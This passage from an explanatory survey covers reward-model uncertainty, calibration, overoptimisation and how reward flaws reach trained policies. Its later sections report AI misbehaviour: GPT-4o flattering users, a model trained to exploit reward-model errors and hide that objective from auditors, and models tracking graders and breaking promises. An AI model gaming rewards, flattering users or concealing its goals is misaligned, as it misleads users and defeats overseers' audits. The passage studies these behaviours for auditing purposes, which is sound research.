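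| All | 88.1 | 88.1 | 78.9 | 78.9 |

The uncertainty is clearly informative, since sending uncertain pairs to the judge gives higher accuracy than sending random ones at every level. The judge took longer on uncertain pairs, but the advantage remained when computing time was equal. With about 540 seconds of computing on RewardBench, an older benchmark than RewardBench 2, accuracy was 90.6% with uncertain pairs and 89.1% with random ones.

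The preference model also made many confident errors in the hard condition. Even with 44.1% of all pairs sent to the judge, accuracy on the hard pairs was 13.6 points below the judge's own. If the judge's verdicts do not vary between runs, then at least 13.6% of the hard pairs were not sent to the judge and were ranked wrongly by the preference model when the judge would have ranked them correctly. On RewardBench's safety questions, at the highest level of routing, sending random pairs to the judge gave higher accuracy than sending uncertain ones (91.6% against 90.0%), which suggests that the preference model was confident in many of its mistakes there.

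Xu and colleagues also trained policies this way. On Arena-Hard, a test of difficult user requests, the policy's win rate was 28.1% without a judge, 29.8% when 18.3% of the training comparisons went to the judge because they were uncertain, and 28.5% when a similar number were chosen at random for the judge. But a smaller random sample gave 26.5%, worse than using no judge, so differences of a point or two may be noise.

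A person can take the judge's place, but in either case the second opinion helps only if it follows the intended standard.

#### Lowering the reward

Developers can also subtract a multiple $k$ of the standard deviation from the estimated reward. This penalty can fail even when the uncertainty estimate is sound. In the original two-feature example, with no conflicting pairs in training, a short correct answer has features (1, 0) and a long wrong one has features (0, 3). Their rewards are 0.2 and 1.8, with standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.99. With $k = 1$, the penalised rewards are −0.75 and 0.81, so the wrong answer still scores much higher. The penalty is nearly the same for both answers because their rewards are about equally uncertain. It is computed separately for each answer, so it ignores the fact that reward functions that overrate length also underrate correctness.

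Penalising the uncertainty in the gap works better here. Under this rule, the developers choose the long answer only if its advantage exceeds the standard deviation of that advantage. The advantage is 1.6 and its standard deviation is 1.9, so they keep the short answer, which is correct. After training on the 50 badly labelled pairs, the advantage is 1.4 and its standard deviation is only 0.35, so this rule chooses the wrong answer too.

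In experiments, penalising disagreement between the reward models in an ensemble has shown little benefit over averaging their scores. Eisenstein and colleagues found only small differences between the plain average and the average minus one standard deviation, though the penalty did slightly better for smaller reward models on the Reddit task. Afrin and Shihab used ensembles of five reward models to choose among 32 solutions to each of 120 mathematics problems. The chosen solution was correct for 13 problems with an uncertainty penalty and 12 with the plain average. The policy rarely solved these problems, so this test could have missed a moderate benefit.

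Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, give uncertain scores less influence on training. Their method applies to a common training algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. In their example, a user asks for a brief tip. A concise, useful answer scores 8, but a padded one scores 20 and raises the group's average to 9. The useful answer is now below average, so training makes it less likely. If the 20 is very uncertain, the method gives that answer less weight. Unlike a penalty for uncertainty, this does not push the policy away from good but unfamiliar answers. The researchers report less exploitation of the reward model and better answers on three datasets.

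#### Collecting labels

New labels on flagged pairs can permanently reduce the uncertainty, and Xu and colleagues suggest adding them to the reward model's training data. In the two-feature example, ten well-labelled conflicting pairs corrected the reward model, but 50 badly labelled ones made it confident in its error. Developers should therefore check some of the new labels against an answer key or a written rule before training on them.

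It is also unclear how well flags identify the pairs most worth labelling. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which choosing pairs by ensemble disagreement did no better than choosing them at random. The members of that ensemble shared a pretrained model, which may explain the result.

### Choosing a threshold

A lower threshold catches more unfamiliar inputs but raises more false alarms. Suppose 5% of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar, and a detector catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 10% of the rest. It raises 400 correct flags and 950 false ones, so only 30% of its flags are right. If a higher threshold catches half of the unfamiliar inputs and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, 57% of its 440 flags are right, but it misses 250 unfamiliar inputs instead of 100.

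The lower threshold requires 910 more checks and avoids 150 misses, so it is the better choice if avoiding one miss is worth more than about six extra checks.

Flagging unfamiliar inputs can also miss most of the reward model's errors. Suppose the model misranks 40% of unfamiliar pairs and 10% of familiar ones, whether or not they are flagged. It then makes 1,150 errors in the 10,000 pairs. At the lower threshold, the flagged pairs contain 255 of these errors, or 22%. The other 895 are in unflagged pairs, mostly familiar ones, and about one unflagged pair in ten is misranked.

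A threshold chosen on one dataset can also flag a very different share of inputs on another. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the same threshold sent the judge 24.1% of RewardBench pairs, 26.7% of RM-Bench pairs and 6.6% of the pairs in policy training. Developers with a fixed budget for checks may prefer to flag a fixed share of inputs, starting with the most uncertain.

### What conformal methods guarantee

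Conformal prediction offers a guarantee that does not depend on the reward model being any good. For preference pairs, the auditor can use it as follows:

1. Set aside $n$ labelled pairs that played no part in training.
2. For each pair, compute how surprising the label is, using the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave it.
3. Sort these values and take the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as the cut-off, where $\alpha$ is the acceptable rate of misses.
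4. For a new pair, keep every possible label whose surprise is no higher than the cut-off.

If both labels remain, the reward model can't separate the answers at the chosen level of confidence, and the auditor can flag the pair. With 99 calibration pairs and $\alpha = 0.1$, the cut-off is the 90th value. If the new pair comes from the same source as the calibration pairs, its surprise is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it falls within the cut-off at least 90% of the time. This requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration pairs and the new pair is equally likely. The guarantee holds even for a poor reward model, but more of its sets contain both labels.

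The guarantee holds on average over all inputs. If 5% of inputs are unfamiliar, a method can reach 90% coverage overall by covering 94% of the familiar inputs and only 14% of the unfamiliar ones. Pan and colleagues prove a stronger result for individual inputs, but it holds only as the calibration set grows without limit, and it assumes that the model learns the distribution of rewards correctly.

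The guarantee also concerns the labels, which may not follow the intended standard. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LatentCP-DPO*, extend it from the labels to the hidden reward differences behind them. This requires the Bradley–Terry model (or a similar model for rankings) to be correct. Otherwise, the chance of missing the true difference can rise from $\alpha$ to

$$\alpha\left(1 + \frac{\Delta}{\gamma}\right),$$

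where $\Delta$ is the average distance between the true preference probabilities and the model's, and $\gamma$ is a second error rate that the user sets below $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.10$ and $\gamma = 0.05$, an average discrepancy of 5 percentage points doubles the permitted miss rate to 20%.

#### When the inputs change

Distribution shift breaks exchangeability because the new pairs come from a different source than the calibration pairs. Suppose an auditor calibrates the original two-feature reward model on thousands of familiar pairs, with $\alpha = 0.15$. The model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.88, and labellers choose it 88% of the time, so the cut-off admits any label with a probability of at least 0.88. The prediction set contains only the correct answer, and coverage is 88%, which meets the 85% target.

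Now the correct answer is shorter by 4. The reward gap is 0.2 − 2.4 = −2.2, so the model gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.90, and the set contains only the wrong answer. If labellers still choose the correct answer 88% of the time, coverage falls to 12%. The auditor sees no flag because the set has only one member.

*C-GRPO* (2026), which uses conformal prediction in policy training, bounds this loss of coverage by the total variation distance between the calibration inputs and the new ones. The distance is 0 if they have the same distribution and 1 if they do not overlap. With a coverage target of 88% and a distance of 0.3, coverage could fall to about 58%. After calibration on school mathematics, actual coverage stayed above this kind of bound even on a set of much harder science questions. In the two-feature example, the distance is 1, so the bound does not guarantee any coverage.

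Coverage can also be too high. *Green SARC* (2026), which predicts the running costs of AI systems, calibrated its predictions on short conversations and used them on long ones. A fixed cut-off covered 98.8% of cases against a target of 90%, so it rejected work unnecessarily. Adjusting the cut-off as results arrived brought coverage back to 90.0%. But the cost of a conversation is known soon after it ends, whereas users of a reward model rarely find out whether a score was right. To adjust the cut-off, they would have to keep collecting labels on the new inputs from judges who apply the intended standard.

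## Whether a flaw in the reward model reaches the trained policy

A shortcut in a reward model may never affect anyone, because the policy may never write answers that earn the extra reward. But training can turn a bias that looks negligible in an audit into a feature of almost every answer. The outcome depends mainly on how large the bias is relative to the penalty for moving away from the starting policy, and on how often the starting policy's answers already have the rewarded feature.

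### How a small bonus becomes a habit

At its exact optimum, which real training only approximates, RLHF multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. Suppose a feature earns a bonus $b$ on top of whatever reward an answer would otherwise get. Suppose also that, among the starting policy's answers, the feature is independent of the rest of the reward. Training then multiplies the odds of the feature by $e^{b/\beta}$:

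$$\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{1-p_{\text{after}}} = e^{b/\beta}\;\frac{p_{\text{before}}}{1-p_{\text{before}}}.$$

With $b = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the odds grow by a factor of about 148. A feature found in 10% of answers rises to about 94%, while one found in a millionth of answers rises only to about 1 in 6,700. The table shows more cases with $\beta = 0.1$. Its last column gives the highest share that best-of-16 can produce, which occurs when every answer with the feature ranks above every answer without it.

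| Share of answers before | Bonus of 0.1 | Bonus of 0.5 | Bonus of 1 | Best-of-16, at most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 23% | 94% | over 99.9% | 81% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 60% | 99.6% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 0.27% | 13% | 96% | 1.6% |
| 0.0001% | 0.0003% | 0.015% | 2.2% | 0.0016% |

Only the ratio $b/\beta$ matters, so developers can't tell whether a reported bias of half a point is large without knowing $\beta$.

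The independence assumption often fails, because a feature may go with better or worse answers. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a result that does not need it. Written in terms of odds, it replaces the factor $e^{b/\beta}$ with

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{feature}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{no feature}\big]},$$

where both averages run over the starting policy's answers to one prompt. The exponential gives most of the weight to the highest-scoring answers, so the average reward can point in the wrong direction. Suppose every answer without the feature scores 0. Of the answers with it, 99 in 100 score −0.2 and one in 100 scores 1. The feature lowers the average reward by about 0.19. With $\beta = 1$, training makes it slightly rarer, but with $\beta = 0.1$, its odds grow by a factor of 220. An auditor who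 looks only at averages would report a mild penalty.

Shapira and colleagues apply this to agreement with false claims. In their experiments, the reward was often higher for agreement, and the difference in reward predicted which way the policy's behaviour moved. They also derive the smallest change to the reward that stops the trained policy from agreeing with false claims more often than the starting policy does. For a single prompt, this change is a penalty on agreement equal to $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio above. If agreement is independent of the rest of the reward, the penalty equals $b$.

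### Features the starting policy rarely writes

Wang and colleagues caution that a policy may never learn some of the biases their automated search found, because the text involved may be very far from anything the starting policy writes. The last row of the table partly supports this. Triple spaces added a little over 1 point of reward on political questions. With $\beta = 0.1$, a bonus of 1 point would raise a feature's frequency from one answer in a million to about one in 46, or from one in 22,000 to half of all answers. A policy at the exact optimum would therefore use even some very rare features.

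Actual training is less likely to pass on a rare flaw because it learns from sampled answers. If one answer in a million has triple spaces, a run that samples 100,000 answers has less than a 10% chance of producing even one. Without an example, training has nothing to reinforce directly. Wang and colleagues' caveat is therefore reasonable for triple spaces, but it applies much less to most of their other findings. Advice to see a mental health professional and quotations attributed to a named official without a citation are ordinary sentences, so a starting policy is much more likely to write them.

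A rare feature may also become common over several generations of models. If developers use each trained policy as the starting point for the next, and the bias stays in the reward, the feature's odds grow by the same factor each time. With a bonus of 0.5 and $\beta = 0.1$, a feature that begins at one in a million reaches 0.015% after one generation, 2.2% after two and 77% after three. An auditor should therefore measure how often the current policy shows a feature, and repeat this whenever the starting policy changes.

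### Measuring overoptimisation

The odds formula follows one feature, but researchers have also measured how the overall quality of answers changes as optimisation continues. An early measurement appears in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Because human judgements are too expensive to collect at every step, Gao and colleagues used a fixed "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models on preference pairs labelled by the gold model, then optimised policies against the smaller models while tracking the gold score.

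The gold score first rose and then fell, even as the smaller model's score kept improving. For reinforcement learning, they described the curve with

$$R(d) = d\,(a - c\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})},$$

where $a$ and $c$ depend on the size of the reward model and its training data. The curve peaks at $d = e^{a/c - 1}$ and returns to its starting level at $d = e^{a/c}$, which is $e$ times as far. In terms of the divergence itself, a policy that moves about 7.4 times as far as the best one has lost everything it gained.

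Best-of-N improved the gold score, and then began to damage it, at a smaller divergence than reinforcement learning did. Larger policies gained less from optimisation but overoptimised by about the same amount. Penalising divergence raised the smaller reward model's score at a given divergence, but did not measurably improve the gold score there. In that experiment, the penalty could still help by stopping the policy earlier.

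*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov et al., 2024) extended the result to direct preference optimisation and similar methods, which train without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's comparisons to measure quality. The same curve fitted the results, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting the training objective for length did not prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse. Smaller models, and models held closer to their starting point, relied more on simple features such as length. Developers who use these methods therefore still face the problem, and auditors have no separate reward model to test.

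*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that repeatedly retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows overoptimisation, but that each round helps less than the one before.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how far a policy should move for a given amount of preference data. They treat the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $M$ be the number of comparisons, $K$ the permitted divergence and $p$ the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. They prove that the average gain in true reward cannot exceed

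$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

One term reflects the fact that a policy that stays close to its starting point can't concentrate on the best answers, even if it can identify them. The other reflects the difficulty of identifying those answers from few comparisons, however far the policy may move. This second limit grows only with the logarithm of the data, so increasing $M$ from 1,000 to 1 million with $p = 1$ raises it by 38%. Aouad and colleagues recommend that the permitted divergence grow at the same slow rate, because a smaller allowance wastes some of the data and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

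The rule explained 97–99% of the variation in results across tests with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons.

Both gold-reward studies use the same standard to label the training data and judge the final policy. Labels can be noisy in some of Aouad and colleagues' experiments, but they do not systematically favour length or flattery. The curves therefore show how much harm comes from limited data and imperfect reward models. If labellers favour a shortcut, the reward model will learn it more firmly from more comparisons, and a divergence limit based on the number of comparisons will be too loose.

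### Training a policy on an inferred reward

An inferred objective can also be tested this way. In the last stage of the Alignment Auditor, Bou and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the original baseline model on the average reward function under their posterior. They compared the resulting policy with one trained on the toxicity classifier used to produce the expert, and repeated the experiment five times with Llama-3.2-1B.

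Training with the reward from the first of the five rounds of inference was unstable, and toxicity ended higher than with the classifier. Many continuations avoided toxic words by being incoherent. To a prompt complaining about writers who profit from other people's trauma, one policy replied only "Edit. And", and to another prompt it replied "Mcument?)". With rewards from the second round onwards, the continuations were fluent and on topic. Toxicity fell about as much as it did with the classifier, and average reward and divergence followed similar paths during training.

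The first-round reward must have scored fragments of text highly. Testing it on ordinary held-out pairs would probably not have exposed this, because neither the expert nor the baseline normally writes such fragments. The later improvement, like the shrinking posterior, may be due to more data and more optimisation steps.

Different rewards can produce the same policy, so the later success is weaker evidence of a "faithful" representation of the model's true training objective than Bou and colleagues claim. In the two-feature example, suppose the starting policy writes only long correct answers and short wrong ones, in equal numbers. The weights (0.2, 0.6) and (2, 0) both give the correct answers 2 more points. With $\beta = 1$, both produce the same policy, which is correct 88% of the time, although one of the rewards depends mostly on length.

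Suppose the starting policy also writes long wrong answers, and each of the three kinds makes up a third of its answers. The table shows the trained policies.

| Weights (correctness, length) | Long and correct | Short and wrong | Long and wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (2, 0) | 79% | 11% | 11% |
| (0.2, 0.6) | 51% | 7% | 42% |

The policies differ only because the starting policy can write the answers on which the two rewards disagree. If two policies agree, that is therefore evidence that their rewards agree on the kinds of text that came up in training. The Alignment Auditor's test used continuations of about 20 tokens, and its prompts came from the same collection as the evidence for the inference.

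The outcome measures also do little to distinguish one reward from another. Many rewards would reduce toxicity, including one for polite or bland text, and average reward rises and then levels off when almost any reward is optimised successfully. Even a policy that wrote nothing would have a toxicity rate of zero. A stricter test would look for prompts and answers on which the candidate rewards disagree, then check whether the two trained policies differ there. In a real audit of a private model, the auditor would have no reference reward for training the second policy, and so could compare the first policy only with the model under audit.

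### Two habits that reached users

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The update combined several training changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers.

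A modest change in weights could have this effect. Suppose the main signal subtracts 0.2 points from a flattering answer and user ratings add 0.3. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, flattery lowers the combined reward by 0.10 points. If it has 50%, flattery raises the reward by 0.05 points. With $\beta = 0.1$, training would cut the odds of flattery by nearly two-thirds in the first case and raise them by about two-thirds in the second. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but it is the company's own early assessment, and no published experiment has tested it by removing one change at a time.

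The checks before release had mostly looked good. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, and users in a small trial liked the new model. The trial measured thumbs-up ratings and preferences, so OpenAI was judging the policy partly by the standard that had helped cause the problem. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, a decision it now calls wrong.

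OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's growing use of the words "goblin" and "gremlin". After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, and the habit grew in later models. A playful "Nerdy" personality that users could select produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin". That is nearly 80 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's output.

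OpenAI compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. Differences between tasks can't explain this result, but answers that mention goblins may also be more playful in other ways. Isolating the words' effect on the score would require counterfactual pairs, which differ only in those words.

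The habit spread beyond the prompts on which it earned reward. As mentions increased under the Nerdy instructions, they rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. The odds formula can't predict this because it treats each prompt separately, whereas a neural network uses the same weights for every prompt. OpenAI also found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the example answers for training GPT-5.5. This suggests that models' own outputs had carried the habit into the training data, which would raise its starting frequency in the next round of training.

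Correcting a reward model does not correct policies that have already learned from it. OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality, removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause. It used the words more than its predecessor had, even though OpenAI never offered the personality with it. OpenAI then added an instruction to its coding product telling the model to avoid the words.

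### Exploiting errors that earned no reward

In these accounts, a policy learned what a reward favoured. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, show that a policy can also exploit errors its training never rewarded. They invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate or penalising advice to see a doctor. They trained Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku on synthetic documents that presented these errors as real, then used example answers and reinforcement learning to teach it to exploit 47 of the errors.

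The trained model also exploited the other five more often, although doing so did not affect its reward. It also exploited new errors described in a prompt. For example, after reading in an article that reward models favour code blocks, it put an unnecessary code block in an answer about solar panels. It followed such claims about reward models more than similar claims about mathematicians or academic reviewers. Without the synthetic documents, the same training produced much less of this behaviour. The model had apparently learned a tendency to do whatever it read that reward models favour.

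An auditor can't assume that a feature will stay rare just because it earned no bonus during training. However, Marks and colleagues built the model to behave this way, using documents that spelled out every error, so the experiment shows that the tendency is possible, not that it is common.

They also trained the model to conceal its objective and asked four teams to investigate it. The three teams with access to the training data all discovered the objective, using between 1.5 and 31 hours of researchers' time. The fourth team could only query the model, and it identified fewer than 15% of the exploited errors in more than 70 hours. The successful teams found the synthetic documents, which made up one in 10,000 of the texts they received, but auditors looking for a real shortcut may have no such written explanation to find.

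Sheshadri and colleagues reproduced the model using Llama 3.3 70B and direct preference optimisation. Their model also exploited errors that they had left out of the preference optimisation, whereas a version trained only to imitate high-reward answers did not generalise in this way. After they trained the preference-optimised model to resist questioning, their automated interrogations almost never obtained a confession. But one feature of a sparse autoencoder trained on the original Llama model was active when the new model exploited many different errors, so access to activations might still help an auditor.

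Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, looked for a similar tendency in a model not designed to have it. They took checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training, and made two copies of each. One copy read documents implying that automated graders reward a certain coding style while another authority, such as the user, wants the opposite. The other copy read documents with these preferences swapped. The difference in behaviour between the copies shows how far their behaviour follows their beliefs about the grader.

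This difference grew as reinforcement learning continued, while similar differences between other authorities stayed small. In a test of whether the model would break a promise to finish a task, what it had read about the grader affected its honesty much more at a late checkpoint than at an early one. These graders check results automatically and are not preference reward models, so the experiment is indirect evidence about the shortcuts discussed here.

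### What laboratories publish

OpenAI's two accounts explain habits that had already appeared in released models. After the GPT-4o update, the company promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when user trials look good. It said the goblin investigation had produced new tools for auditing model behaviour. The promised tests examine the policy, so they can catch a shortcut in the reward model only after it has affected the policy's behaviour.

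The system cards Anthropic publishes with its models include some evidence from training. According to Højmark and colleagues, the card for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that a monitor of the model's activations detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled reinforcement learning episodes. The card for Fable 5 reports that the model increasingly tracks whether it can exploit its environment for reward. These results also describe the policy and don't show which errors the reward contains.

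Outside auditors can test the reward models that Skywork and AllenAI released, but for OpenAI's Nerdy reward they have only the published summary. If training alone caused the 175% rise in mentions of goblins, then by the odds formula the bonus would have to be about as large as $\beta$. OpenAI reports the share of datasets in which outputs with creature words scored higher, but not how much higher they scored or the value of $\beta$, so readers cannot check whether the difference in reward was large enough to explain the rise.
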